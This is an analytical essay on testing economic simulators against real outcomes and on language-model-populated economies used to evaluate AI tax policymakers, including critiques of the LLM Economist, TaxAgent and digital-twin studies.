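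## How well economic simulators have matched what then happened

Researchers can test a simulator by leaving some years of data out of the fitting, running it through those years and comparing the results with official statistics. A few groups have gone further and published forecasts before the events. Either test yields an accuracy figure, but a simulator can match the real economy in three separate ways, and the figure usually covers only one of them.

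Let $Y_t(g)$ be a country's output in year $t$ if its government follows policy $g$, and let $\hat Y_t(g)$ be the simulated figure. A simulator tracks levels if $\hat Y_t(g)$ stays close to $Y_t(g)$ for the policy actually in force. It catches turning points if it gets the timing right when output starts to fall or recover. It predicts the effect of an untried policy $g'$ if

$$\hat Y_t(g')-\hat Y_t(g)\;\approx\;Y_t(g')-Y_t(g)$$

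Statisticians can measure $Y_t(g)$, but nobody ever observes $Y_t(g')$.

Output in a rich country grows by roughly 2 per cent in most years, so a program that only extends the trend will track the level of output well. But it will miss every recession, and because it contains no taxes, its forecast is the same under any tax. A simulator can also be wrong about the level of output but right about the effects of policies, because errors that all the policies share cancel out when their results are compared.

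An AI policymaker chooses a policy by comparing scores, so only the simulator's accuracy about the effects of policies directly affects whether the policymaker chooses well. The other two kinds of match are indirect evidence. A simulator that gets levels badly wrong may lack a mechanism that also matters for policy, and one that never produces a recession can't show how a policymaker would handle one.

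### Learning household behaviour from interviews

Mi and colleagues tested the Economic World Model, the partly learned simulator described at the start, in all three ways. The household interviews come from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which interviews the same families every quarter. They trained one network to predict spending, using 32,401 pairs of interviews with 19,371 households between 2014 and 2018, and another to predict working hours. They used the 2019 interviews to choose among versions of each network, then tested the chosen versions on interviews from 2020 to 2024.

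Each network receives a household's characteristics, some changes in its circumstances between two interviews, and what it did at the first one. The network then predicts a change and adds it to the starting point:

$$\hat a_1 = a_0 + \Delta\hat a$$

Here $a_0$ is the household's actual spending or hours at the first interview, and $\hat a_1$ is the prediction for the later one.

In the best result, the simulated and real distributions of spending overlap by 94.9 per cent. To calculate this, the researchers sort households into spending bands, take the smaller of the real and simulated shares in each band, and add these up. A band with 30 per cent of real households and 25 per cent of simulated ones contributes 25 points. The measure ignores which household spends what, so swapping two households' predicted spending would not change the score. Each prediction also starts from the household's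 actual spending a few months earlier, so much of the overlap exists before the network predicts anything.

The networks predict individual changes poorly. Mi and colleagues score them by dividing the typical error by the standard deviation of the real changes. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who predicted the average change for every household would score 1. The networks score 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for hours. Subtracting the square of each score from 1 gives the share of variation they account for, which is about 22 per cent for spending changes and 11 per cent for hours.

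The scores for levels, 0.55 for spending and 0.52 for hours, look much better because the same errors are divided by the larger variation in levels. Assigning everyone the average change would give about 0.62 for spending and 0.55 for hours.

A simulation of the whole economy can be accurate even if its predictions for individual households are weak. Families buy cars, fall ill and misremember what they spent, and no model could predict all of that. If the resulting errors are random, they largely cancel out across thousands of households.

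The test revealed two systematic errors that matter for taxes, and such errors don't cancel out. One is that the simulator has far too few people who don't work. In the test years, 24.1 per cent of the sample reported working no hours, but only 7.0 per cent of the predictions implied this. The gap matters because taxes and pensions influence whether people work at all, for instance when they decide whether to retire early.

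The network's other error was to overestimate how much households cut their spending when their income fell. It predicted that their median spending would drop by about 8 per cent, but it dropped by about 3. A tax rise also reduces the income people can spend, so if the simulated households react to it as they react to other losses, they will cut back too much. The comparison can't show whether this would happen, because incomes in the survey fell for many reasons and people may treat a tax differently from a lost job.

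### Accurate levels and a missed recession

Mi and colleagues tuned the textbook equations that turn these household decisions into national totals by trying 512 combinations of constants and keeping the one that best matched the American economy of 2015 to 2019. On the random events used in the search, this combination reduced the mismatch by 45.1 per cent compared with the starting values. On new random events in the same years, the reduction was 33.0 per cent. It was smaller because the chosen combination had partly fitted the random events used in the search, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. For 2020 to 2025, the reduction fell to 16.8 per cent because those years were unlike the ones used for fitting.

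The researchers then ran the simulator from 2014 to 2025 without correction. As a benchmark, they used their own implementation of a model that the economist Mark Gertler published in 1999 to study government debt and pensions. The table gives typical errors for 2020 to 2024, in per cent for levels and in percentage points for yearly growth.

| | Economic World Model | Gertler's model |
|---|---|---|
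| Output, level | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Consumption, level | 7.3 | 30.2 |
| Capital, level | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Output, yearly growth | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Consumption, yearly growth | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The Economic World Model is clearly better at matching levels but no better at matching the growth of output or consumption. Both models missed the 2020 contraction entirely.

A model can miss a recession and still predict the level of output fairly accurately if the recovery is quick. For example, an economy that normally grows by 2.5 per cent a year might shrink by 2 per cent one year and grow by 6 per cent the next. A forecast of 2.5 per cent growth for both years would be 4.5 percentage points too high in the first year and 3.5 points too low in the second. These errors mostly cancel, so after two years the forecast level of output would be only about 1 per cent too high.

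In a second test, Mi and colleagues retuned the simulator's constants each year on the previous five years, then restarted it from the actual state of the economy. Its forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of actual output, consumption and capital. That is good, but most of the accuracy comes from starting at the true figures for 2023. Capital changes by only a few per cent a year, and in a calm year the rule "last year's figure plus the usual growth" is usually close. Gertler built his model to explain how debt affects different generations, so beating its forecasts is little evidence that the simulator would beat that rule.

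It would be unfair to blame an economic model for not foreseeing a virus. A better question is whether it responds correctly once someone tells it about the shock, so Mi and colleagues imposed one by reducing the hours worked in 2020 to 92 per cent of what households had planned. Output then fell by 3.3 per cent and consumption by 4.4 per cent, while wages and the ratio of debt to output rose, all in the same direction as the real figures. After the researchers lifted the limit in 2021, growth compared with reality as follows:

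| Growth in 2021 | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| Output | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Consumption | 3.1% | 8.5% |

The close match on hours is limited evidence of the simulator's accuracy, because removing a limit on hours is bound to raise them, and the researchers chose 92 per cent as a hypothetical figure rather than an estimate of the real shock. Consumption depended more on how the simulated households chose to react, and its recovery was well under half as large as the real one.

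Some recessions, like the one in 2008, start inside the economy, and a simulator could in principle produce those without an outside shock. Hommes and Poledna argue in *Forecasting economic crises* that standard models are badly suited to this. Economists usually solve these models by approximating the economy with straight-line relationships around its normal state, which removes the feedback loops that turn a bad quarter into a crisis. Agent-based models keep those loops. This argument shows only that agent-based models could predict turning points, because a model that can generate a crisis may generate it in the wrong year.

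### Nine million simulated Austrians

According to the survey *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), attempts to fit agent-based models to a whole economy go back to 1974, and the most influential so far is a model of Austria. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulates all of the country's nearly nine million inhabitants and its firms, in more than 60 industries. Input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, determine who supplies whom. The simulated people and firms follow simple rules and forecast growth and inflation by extrapolating from the recent past.

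Poledna and colleagues set the model to the real state of Austria in each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019 and let it forecast up to three years ahead. They compared it with four other methods. An autoregression (AR) predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's growth in a single equation. A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same for eight series that influence one another, and an error-correction model adds long-run relationships between them. The fourth was a DSGE model, in which households and firms plan ahead. These are the typical errors for GDP in per cent, worked out from the published comparisons:

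| Model | One quarter ahead | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| Error-correction model | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |

The agent-based model forecast GDP about as well as the DSGE model and the single equation, and its differences from the AR and the VAR were not statistically significant at any horizon. Poledna and colleagues claim only that it can compete with standard methods, which was new for a model of this kind. The test was in some ways easier than real forecasting because it used final, revised statistics, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. It also ran from after the financial crisis until just before the pandemic, when there were few sharp turning points.

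Forecasts for individual industries were more uneven. The model did better than a VAR for construction, but its three-year error for real estate was almost four times the VAR's. When the researchers supplied the real paths of exports, imports and government spending, the model's three-year error for GDP fell from about 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, and the error of a comparable single-equation model fell to 1.4 per cent. More than half of the model's original error therefore came from variables it isn't designed to explain, so the accuracy of its GDP forecasts is weak evidence of how well it simulates people.

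*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) describes a model of Austria that uses the same type of industry data as the earlier work but very different behavioural rules, with firms that form, compete and close. It reports similar forecasting accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation, and concludes that the input-output table, not the behaviour of the simulated people and firms, mainly makes such forecasts accurate. That conclusion goes too far, since a single equation with no input-output table does about as well. But if models with such different behavioural rules forecast equally well, a good forecast can't show which rules are right. This matters for testing tax policy because taxes work by changing behaviour.

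Investment is especially hard to forecast. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) gives the Austrian model more realistic rules and better calibration, and extends it to 38 countries. In its example of Austria from 2015 to 2018, the new version predicts consumption well, but neither version predicts investment well. This matters for policy because many taxes and subsidies affect growth mainly through investment.

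### Forecasts of the 2020 lockdowns

Lockdowns were a harder test, because no data existed on closing a modern economy. In May 2020, a group based mostly in Oxford predicted that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent lower than at the end of 2019. The median forecast of banks and research institutes at the time was a fall of 16.6 per cent, and the Bank of England's was about 30 per cent. The statistical office later estimated the fall at 22.1 per cent.

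Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, explain how the model works and examine why it did so well. It follows 55 industries day by day. Each keeps a stock of inputs and has to cut production only if an essential one runs out. To decide which inputs were essential, Pichler and colleagues asked industry analysts what each industry could do without for two months. Many older models treat every input as essential, so closing restaurants stops steelworks, because steelmakers buy restaurant meals. Others let firms replace any input with any other, so a steelworks could make up for a shortage of iron by buying more meals.

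The researchers then reran the model with 30 combinations of assumptions, pairing each of six about how severely the lockdown hit each industry with each of five about how essential inputs are. Most of the 30 came within 10 points of the actual fall in total output, but two overestimated it by about 30. The original forecast predicted the total about as well as any version designed with hindsight. The researchers chose not to search for the best-fitting settings, because fitting a model to a single event would mostly capture what was peculiar to that event.

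Large errors for individual industries cancelled out in the total. In the original forecast, the average industry was off by about 14 percentage points. Even in the version the researchers later preferred, car production fell to 63 per cent of its normal level, compared with a little over 20 per cent in reality. Air transport fell to about 50 per cent in the model and to 3 per cent in reality. Among its successes, the model correctly predicted that makers of cement and similar materials would recover in June because builders, their main customers, had gone back to work.

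Several mixes of assumptions fit the total fall of 22.1 per cent about equally well, because harsher closures with more flexible firms can produce the same fall as milder closures with more rigid ones. The total therefore can't show which mix is right, even though the mixes lead to different conclusions about what a government should have reopened first that May. With Pichler and colleagues' preferred assumption about inputs, closing 80 per cent of the repair and installation industry, which makes up less than half a per cent of the economy, cuts total output by about half within a month. If firms can replace any input with any other, closing a single industry does limited damage.

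The researchers also think their most accurate closure scenario worked because it included firms that shut without being ordered to, as British carmakers did. The match therefore reflects the combined effect of the rules and people's own caution, as in the pandemic version of the AI Economist, but a government deciding whether to impose the rules needs to know the effect of the rules alone. The record supports using the model for forecasting much more strongly than for evaluating policy, although the journal version, *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input output model* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2022), describes it as useful for both.

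The Austrian forecast has a similar weakness. In April 2020, Poledna and colleagues simulated a shutdown lasting until mid-May and found that GDP would fall by slightly more than 6 per cent that year. It actually fell by 6.6 per cent. They did not run the other four methods on this case, so we can't tell whether a simpler model would have done worse. The match is also partly a coincidence, because Austria shut down again in November and the simulation did not include that.

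The simulated fall left GDP almost seven points below the model's forecast without a pandemic. This gap includes a drop in foreign trade that the researchers took from an outside forecaster's scenario. Trade would have collapsed even if Austria had kept its shops open, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the Austrian lockdown alone.

These two forecasts are still the best evidence here that a simulator can be useful outside past experience. Both teams supplied the shock themselves, and the models worked out how far the damage would spread without having to predict a turning point. They could do this because the links between industries change slowly and a lack of parts stops a factory in much the same way in any year, whereas people's reactions to a new tax have no such fixed basis.

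### Two answers about government borrowing

Mi and colleagues also used the Economic World Model to ask what would have happened under a different policy. In their main example, the US government borrows heavily from 2014 on, so that its debt rises from 101 to 180 per cent of GDP by 2018, and then reduces it to 121 per cent by 2024. On the comparison path, debt reaches the same 121 per cent gradually. In both cases, equal changes in every household's taxes make up the difference. They ran the same experiment in Gertler's model and compared the short-run effects of early borrowing:

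| | Economic World Model | Gertler's model |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | +0.684% | +0.242% |
| Total investment | −2.193% | −1.948% |
| Productive capital | unchanged | −1.475% |
| Output | +0.098% | −0.489% |

In both models, people spend more and total investment falls when the government postpones taxes, but the kind of investment that falls differs. In Gertler's model, government borrowing leaves less money for machines and buildings, so the capital stock shrinks and output falls with it. In the Economic World Model, only inventories shrink. Investment in machines and buildings was the same as on the comparison path in every run up to 2020, which suggests that it doesn't depend on government borrowing over those years.

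An AI policymaker told to raise output would therefore have a reason to borrow early in one model and a reason not to in the other. No data exist to test which model is right, because the United States did not raise its debt to 180 per cent of GDP in those years, and Mi and colleagues accept that the comparison can't settle the question. The Economic World Model tracks capital better than any other total, with an error of 0.7 per cent against 3.2 per cent for Gertler's model, but debt followed its real path in that test, so the result doesn't show how capital would respond to a surge in borrowing.

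Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of a smaller policy. In 2008, the US government sent out tax rebates in an effectively random order, set by the last two digits of people's Social Security numbers, and the Consumer Expenditure Survey asked households about the payments. Comparing families who were paid early with those still waiting shows how much a rebate raised spending. Mi and colleagues could run their simulated households through the same months and check whether they spend as much of the money. A match would be direct evidence that the simulation can predict a policy's effect, though only for one-off payments and not for a new income tax.

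### A planner scored in the model it planned with

The study's last test compares two ways for the AI policymaker, the DeepSeek language model, to choose policies: trying them out in the simulator first, or setting them directly. When DeepSeek was told to raise GDP and controlled taxes, simulated GDP at the end of 2025 was 8.89 per cent higher if it tried policies out first, or 10.29 per cent higher if an epidemic struck in 2020. When it controlled pensions instead, the gains were 2.05 per cent without the epidemic and 2.69 per cent with it.

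Mi and colleagues describe these gains as simulated. They calculated them in the same simulator that the planning version had used to test its policies beforehand, an advantage the version that decided directly did not have. Finding policies that score well there still isn't trivial, since the language model has to propose sensible candidates and interpret the results correctly.

A small example shows how misleading such a score can be. Suppose that cutting income tax by $x$ percentage points changes GDP by $0.8x-0.02x^2$ per cent in the simulator, but by $0.3x-0.02x^2$ per cent in reality, because real people increase their working hours less. The planner finds that a 20-point cut is best in the simulator. A policymaker without the simulator relies on general knowledge and cuts income tax by 5 points.

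| | GDP in the simulator | GDP in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, cut of 20 points | +8.0% | −2.0% |
| Direct decision, cut of 5 points | +3.5% | +1.0% |

The planner wins by 4.5 points in the simulator and loses by 3 in reality.

In the real study, the gain also depends on how people's working hours respond to taxes. Under the planner's lower and less progressive income taxes, people in the simulation worked 13.29 per cent more hours by 2025 than under the direct decisions. If labour accounts for about two thirds of output in the production formula, a common assumption, those hours alone would raise GDP by about 8.7 per cent, nearly the whole gain. The network that predicted the hours explained 11 per cent of the variation in people's real changes in hours and predicted far too few people without work. It was trained on data from 2014 to 2018, which include only one large change in federal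 income tax, the cuts of 2018. Because those cuts reached most taxpayers at the same time, the data gave the network little basis for separating their effect on working hours from the effects of everything else that happened that year.

A fairer test would score the planned policy in a second simulator, as Hinterlang and Tänzer did with their interest-rate rules. Gertler's model was already available for policies that work through borrowing. If the planned policy did worse than the direct decision in the second simulator, researchers would learn that the gain depended on an assumption the two models don't share, and could look for a past reform that tests that assumption.

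## Economies populated by language models

The simulated households described so far follow a formula, learn by trial and error, or copy families in a survey. Several research groups now ask a language model what each household would do. A language model can read a policy described in plain words and return a decision, even if no government has tried the policy and no survey covers it. That makes it attractive for testing AI policymakers, but the decisions are only useful if real people would react similarly.

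### How a language model plays a household

Researchers first write a profile for each household. They take an age, an occupation and an income from census or survey data and turn them into a short description, for example of a 45-year-old teacher. At each simulated day or month, a program adds the household's current situation, such as its wage, the tax rates, and what it earned and paid last time. The program also adds a memory, which is a text listing earlier decisions and their results. The language model replies in a fixed format, for instance with a number of working hours. Ordinary code reads that number, works out pay and tax, and updates the economy. In symbols,

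$$a_{i,t} = M(\text{profile}_i,\ \text{memory}_{i,t},\ \text{conditions}_t)$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the decision of household $i$ at time $t$ and $M$ is the language model. Nobody retrains $M$ during a run, so a household can learn only through the text in its memory. $M$ is also usually the same for everyone. A hundred households are then one model reading a hundred descriptions.

### The LLM Economist

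In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model for both the taxpayers and the government. Most of their experiments have 100 workers. Each worker has a fixed skill, which works like an hourly wage. The researchers drew the skills from a distribution fitted to incomes in the 2023 American Community Survey, a large yearly US Census Bureau survey. Workers choose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week, pay tax on what they earn, and share the revenue equally. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, makes all the decisions in the main experiments.

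There are two versions of the workers. In the first, all workers have the same utility function, the value of after-tax income minus the burden of effort. The prompt includes how a worker's utility changed after the last decision and advice on which way to go next. In one sample prompt, utility fell when the worker worked less, so the advice is to work more than 10 hours. A few lines of code could follow that advice. The language model is searching for the maximum of a formula, and the worker's occupation and opinions don't change that formula.

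In the second version they do make a difference:

$$u = \frac{\hat z^{\,1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - \psi\, l^{\delta} - (1-s)\,\phi$$

Here $\hat z$ is income after tax, $l$ is hours worked, and $s$ is set by the language model to 1 if the worker is satisfied with the tax and 0 if not. The penalty $\phi$ is large enough to halve a dissatisfied worker's utility. In one example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 wants to keep at least 65 cents of the next dollar she earns and to pay less than 25 per cent of her income in tax. She keeps 68 cents and pays about 22 per cent, so the model marks her as satisfied.

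A language model also wrote the profiles, including their opinions about tax. The entrepreneur feels that higher taxes punish success, and the teacher regards taxes as a civic duty. Karten and colleagues report that teachers stay satisfied over a wide range of working hours, while entrepreneurs become dissatisfied beyond 50 hours a week. These results mostly reflect what was written into the profiles. The workers' incomes were based on census data, but their opinions weren't based on any survey of taxpayers.

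The AI policymaker receives the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores, and the best tax schedule so far. At the start of each tax year, it can change each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt first encourages it to try different rates and later to settle on the best. Without the instruction to settle, its welfare score fell from 85 to 63 per cent of the best achievable. Lengthening the tax year from 8 to 128 steps raised the score from 62 to 90 per cent, because workers had time to adapt, but longer years brought no further gain.

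The welfare score is the sum of $u_i/z_i$, where $u_i$ is a person's utility and $z_i$ is their income before tax, so poorer people count for more. This means the score can rise when a tax makes someone worse off. For example, a worker with an income of 100 and a utility of 50 adds 0.50 to the score. If a tax leads her to work less, so that her income falls to 80 and her utility to 45, she adds 0.56. Incomes before tax stayed roughly stable in the reported run, so the AI policymaker doesn't seem to have exploited this much, but a stronger optimiser might.

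### Against the Saez tax and the US tax

Karten and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that the AI policymaker improves welfare relative to the Saez tax. In the version with satisfaction and seven brackets, the AI policymaker's schedule scored 93 per cent higher than the US federal rates, while the schedule labelled Saez scored 114 per cent higher. The Saez tax also scored higher than the AI policymaker's schedule in the version without satisfaction, which had three brackets. Overall, the AI policymaker's results were within 10 to 35 per cent of the Saez results.

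The two Saez schedules are unusual because both start from the AI policymaker's own solution. With seven brackets, the researchers varied that solution step by step and kept the variant with the highest welfare, which is a local search that doesn't use Saez's formula. With three brackets, they used the formula with elasticities estimated around the same solution. They argue that Saez's method could not find the best schedule without such a starting point. But Zheng and colleagues tuned a Saez tax in Gather-Trade-Build without one, so an independent Saez tax was worth trying here too.

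Much of the 93 per cent lead over the US tax may come from removing the penalty for dissatisfaction. If every worker were dissatisfied under the US rates and satisfied under the new ones, utility would double and welfare would rise by 100 per cent, even if nobody's income or working hours changed. The paper plots one worker's utility, and that worker's gain over the run came largely from removing the penalty. Llama set the new taxes and also judged whether workers were satisfied with them. A breakdown of the gain into income, effort and satisfaction would show how much of the lead came from those judgements.

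### Letting the simulated workers vote

In another variant, workers vote at the end of each tax year to keep the current policymaker or replace it with a challenger. The candidates write short platforms. One plans to promise lower rates on middle incomes and a tax rebate for research, reasoning that founders will support it and teachers won't object to a small tax increase on the highest incomes.

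With three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility. With 100 workers, the policymaker changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a good tax schedule came in and drifted when a bad one did. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can outperform a fixed optimal tax when people's preferences differ, but jumps in welfare during a run are weak evidence for that, since a government has to accept the bad years along with the good ones.

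They also suggest that voting mitigates the Lucas critique, because the rules now evolve together with the economy. But the critique is that nobody knows how real people will behave under a new rule, and letting simulated voters choose the rule doesn't tell us that. They also found that a majority exploited a minority without being told to. This is interesting but not surprising, since two out of three voters can always outvote the third, and Llama's training text is bound to include many discussions of majorities that do so.

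### A second AI tax collector

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, built a similar but more complex economy. Fifty households decide each month how much to work and spend, and review their past decisions every quarter. Hand-written rules adjust wages, prices and interest rates. The score is equality multiplied by average wealth. Over 120 months, the AI policymaker did no better than the Saez tax or the US tax for the first 40 months, then outperformed both. Inflation under its taxes was around 8 per cent, which Wang and colleagues call healthy, though most central banks aim for about 2 per cent.

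The economy without taxes performed worst, with unemployment above 10 per cent and little growth in wealth. The researchers see this as consistent with real evidence and as an advantage over traditional models. But it could equally follow from the wage and price rules they wrote. If redistribution raises spending, and the rules turn spending into jobs, then any redistributive tax will do better than no tax, whoever sets it.

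### A town that hardly spends

The most informative study of such populations, *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), has no AI policymaker. It places 100 simulated people in a copy of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 real places and 3,981 priced menu items. The people work shifts, buy food and talk to one another, and some own businesses whose prices and wages they can change. The researchers ran the simulation 91 times, mostly for two simulated weeks, and recorded 2.44 million decisions.

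The total number of rupees also matched the sum of all balances in each of the 41,328 simulated hours the researchers recorded. This rules out bookkeeping errors that could create or destroy income unnoticed, but it can't show that people would behave this way. The accounting also let the researchers follow money through the town in two experiments.

In the first, they raised tourist arrivals twelvefold, from 0.5 to 6 an hour. Revenue was 4.62 times as high, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each of those took in about 3.07 times as much. But total wages rose by only 3 per cent, which could be chance, so the share of revenue that went to wages fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Owners changed only about 0.3 per cent of menu prices.

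In the second, they gave 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of a typical person's wealth, to 20 randomly chosen people. Nearly 13 days later, those people still held 96.7 per cent of the money. Two estimates of the share they spent were 3.3 and 4.0 per cent, neither distinguishable from zero. Regmi and colleagues compare these estimates with 20 to 50 per cent for human households.

That comparison is too harsh, because the simulation covered only two weeks, while one of the studies behind the human range measured spending over three-month periods. If the simulated people had kept spending at the same slow pace for three months, they would have spent 23 to 28 per cent of the grant, which is inside the human range. Nobody knows whether they would have. Real households often spend much of a windfall soon after it arrives, and the simulated people did not. But the experiment needs a longer run before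 it can count as a clear failure.

The cause of the frozen prices is also unclear. Owners used the tool for changing a price about 18 times in a run, out of some 28,000 actions. The language model may be poor at imitating a café owner in high season, or the prompt may not have made price changes seem like part of the job. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try reminding owners that they could raise wages. If adding one sentence to the prompt would restore the missing link between tourism and wages, the simulated economy's response to a shock depends on how the prompt is worded.

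People's ranking by wealth changed more in longer tests. After two weeks it had hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96 with the starting order), but the correlation fell to 0.83 over 12 weeks and to 0.75 in the only run of 26 weeks. Stable wealth is realistic over two weeks, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a lasting feature of the economy, or to score a tax after two weeks when it needs a year to take effect.

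The researchers then replaced the language model, a Qwen model from Alibaba, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and kept the town the same. Every outcome they measured changed, each in the same direction in all nine pairs of runs. Median wealth was 23 per cent lower, and 62 per cent more people moved between fifths of the wealth distribution. Removing people's memory had no detectable effect on economic outcomes, though with six pairs of runs the researchers could have detected only a large effect.

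Part of this difference is technical. Attempts at economic actions such as buying failed about twice as often under gpt-oss-20b, which affects wealth but does not reflect any view about money. The cause of the difference hardly matters to someone testing a policy. If one simulated public is 23 per cent poorer than another under identical rules, a subsidy may look necessary in one town and wasteful in the other, and there is no data on real residents to show which result to believe.

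### What Google DeepMind's ranking rests on

Google DeepMind's paper *Economic Policy for AGI* sounds like a larger test of the same kind. It assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies for a future in which AI displaces human workers. The abstract attributes this assessment to an "automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology". The scenarios range from mild disruption to an economy almost without paid work. The paper recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold. This strategy is meant to be the one a government would regret least whichever scenario comes true.

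That phrase could describe two different procedures. The agents could be simulated households and firms that live under each policy, with the ranking based on what happens to them. Or they could be language models that read a description of each policy and grade it, with no economy involved. The abstract mentions no simulated population, economic model or measured outcome.

Jacobs and Imas (2026), both economists at Google DeepMind, evaluate eleven policies in an essay with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*. Their criteria are agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, feasibility, and durability across scenarios. A simulator could estimate household incomes under a negative income tax, but it has no obvious way to compute democratic empowerment or whether a parliament would pass the law, so a person or a model has to grade those.

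If that reading is right, the ranking depends on language models' judgement, the texts they learned from, and the criteria that people chose for them. It may still be a sensible summary of what economists have written, but it would not be evidence of how anyone reacts to a negative income tax. It also would not add to an AI system's record in simulations, because no simulated economy produced the scores.

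### Comparing the models with the people they imitate

A direct way to check a simulated person is to base one on a real person and ask both the same questions. Joon Sung Park and colleagues did this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer a long social survey as each person would. Its answers matched theirs 69 per cent of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their earlier answers 81 per cent of the time, so the model was 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing their original answers.

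The corresponding figure for games where players divide real money, based on correlations, was 66 per cent. When the model received only demographic facts instead of an interview, its survey result fell from 85 to 71 per cent. The workers in the LLM Economist are closer to the demographic-only version, since their profiles combine demographic facts with invented opinions and use no interviews.

Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) reported a less favourable result in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. They built a simulated twin of each member of a panel of about 2,000 Americans, using the person's earlier answers to some 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in all, on panel members and their twins. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for around 4 per cent of the differences between people. The twins'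 answers varied less than the people's, and the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. If 80 per cent of people answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes is right 80 per cent of the time but shows no correlation with individual answers. A model can match most answers by predicting the most common one, but to score well on correlation it has to predict how people differ. A tax simulator has to predict both the average response and which people will work less, because the effect of a tax on high incomes depends on how a small and untypical group reacts.

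Both studies measured answers and choices made in a single sitting, not how many hours people work in the year after a tax reform, which is harder to imitate and matters more here.

### From believable individuals to reliable totals

A simulated economy can be wrong in total even when each household in it is believable. For example, a person who banks a grant of 5,000 rupees sounds prudent, but if everyone in a town does the same, there is no second round of spending. Reading individual explanations can't reveal this error, because each choice makes sense and the error is in how often people make it.

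Modelers usually rely on individual errors to cancel out across a large population. With language models there is a reason to doubt that they will, since one network makes all the decisions and its habits affect everyone. If each household's error has a standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two households' errors have the correlation $\rho$, the error $\bar e$ in the average of $N$ households has the variance

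$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

If each household's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 10$ per cent and there are $N = 100$ households, the average is off by about 1 per cent when the errors are independent. When the errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, the average is off by about 5.5 per cent, and using a million households reduces this only to 5.48 per cent. Karten and colleagues have run their simulator with up to 1,000 workers and present this as support for modelling complex economies. Adding workers helps to represent rare groups, but it can't remove an error that all the workers share.

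The missing variety also matters, even when the average is correct. Suppose half of all families spend an entire tax rebate because they are short of cash, and the other half save all of it. Giving every family 100 dollars then raises spending by an average of 50 dollars per family. A simulated population in which every family spends half gives the same result. But if the government sends the money only to families short of cash, real families spend all 100 dollars while simulated ones spend 50. The simulation would therefore pass a test based on the general rebate but underestimate spending from the targeted one by half.

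*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, a 2025 review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg that Regmi and colleagues cite, identifies validation as the weak point of these simulations. Older agent-based models have the same weakness, but a critic can read and change the rule that makes a household save too much. Critics can't do this with a language model because nobody knows where the rule is.

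### When the public has read the textbook

Language models are trained on text that includes economics textbooks, newspaper columns about tax and published studies of past reforms. A simulated worker may cut her hours after a tax rise because the model is good at predicting how people behave in general, or because its training text often included the claim that higher taxes discourage work. These two causes are hard to tell apart because both produce a reasonable number and explanation.

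Karten and colleagues count it as a success that their system recovers the tradeoff between equality and efficiency found in optimal tax theory. This is weak evidence that the simulated public behaves like real people, because the tradeoff is already in the inputs. It is in the formula in the version with a fixed utility function, and in the profiles and probably also the training text in the version with opinions. Economists want a simulated public partly to find out where the theory is wrong about people, and a simulation that reproduces the theory will also reproduce those errors.

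Historical tests have the same problem. Simulating a population's response to the American tax rebates of 2008 would be a good test of a network trained on interviews from other years, but a poor test of a language model, which was probably trained on several papers that report how much families spent.

A second kind of circularity arises when the policymaker and the public are the same model. In the LLM Economist's main experiments, Llama sets the taxes, chooses the working hours and decides who is satisfied. If Llama is wrong about how entrepreneurs behave, its simulated entrepreneurs will behave in the same wrong way, and its tax schedule will suit them. The shared mistake will then produce a high welfare score. The experiments of Gasztowtt and colleagues avoid this problem because their language models set policy for simulated people trained by reinforcement learning.

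Changing the language model can help show whether a result depends on the policymaker or the workers, if researchers change one side at a time. Karten and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 97.8 per cent and GPT-4o 98.2 per cent of the best welfare, against 90.0 per cent for Llama. They describe this as swapping the model used in the simulation, so the gain could come from a better policymaker, from workers who adapt better, or from a closer match between them. Wang and colleagues came closer to changing only one side by running the government on two different language models, and found that it kept its lead with both.

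A full check needs two models, A and B, and four runs. Write $s_{AB}$ for the welfare score when A sets policy for a public played by B, as a percentage of the best achievable for that public. The advantage of governing one's own copies is

$$\frac{s_{AA}+s_{BB}}{2} - \frac{s_{AB}+s_{BA}}{2}$$

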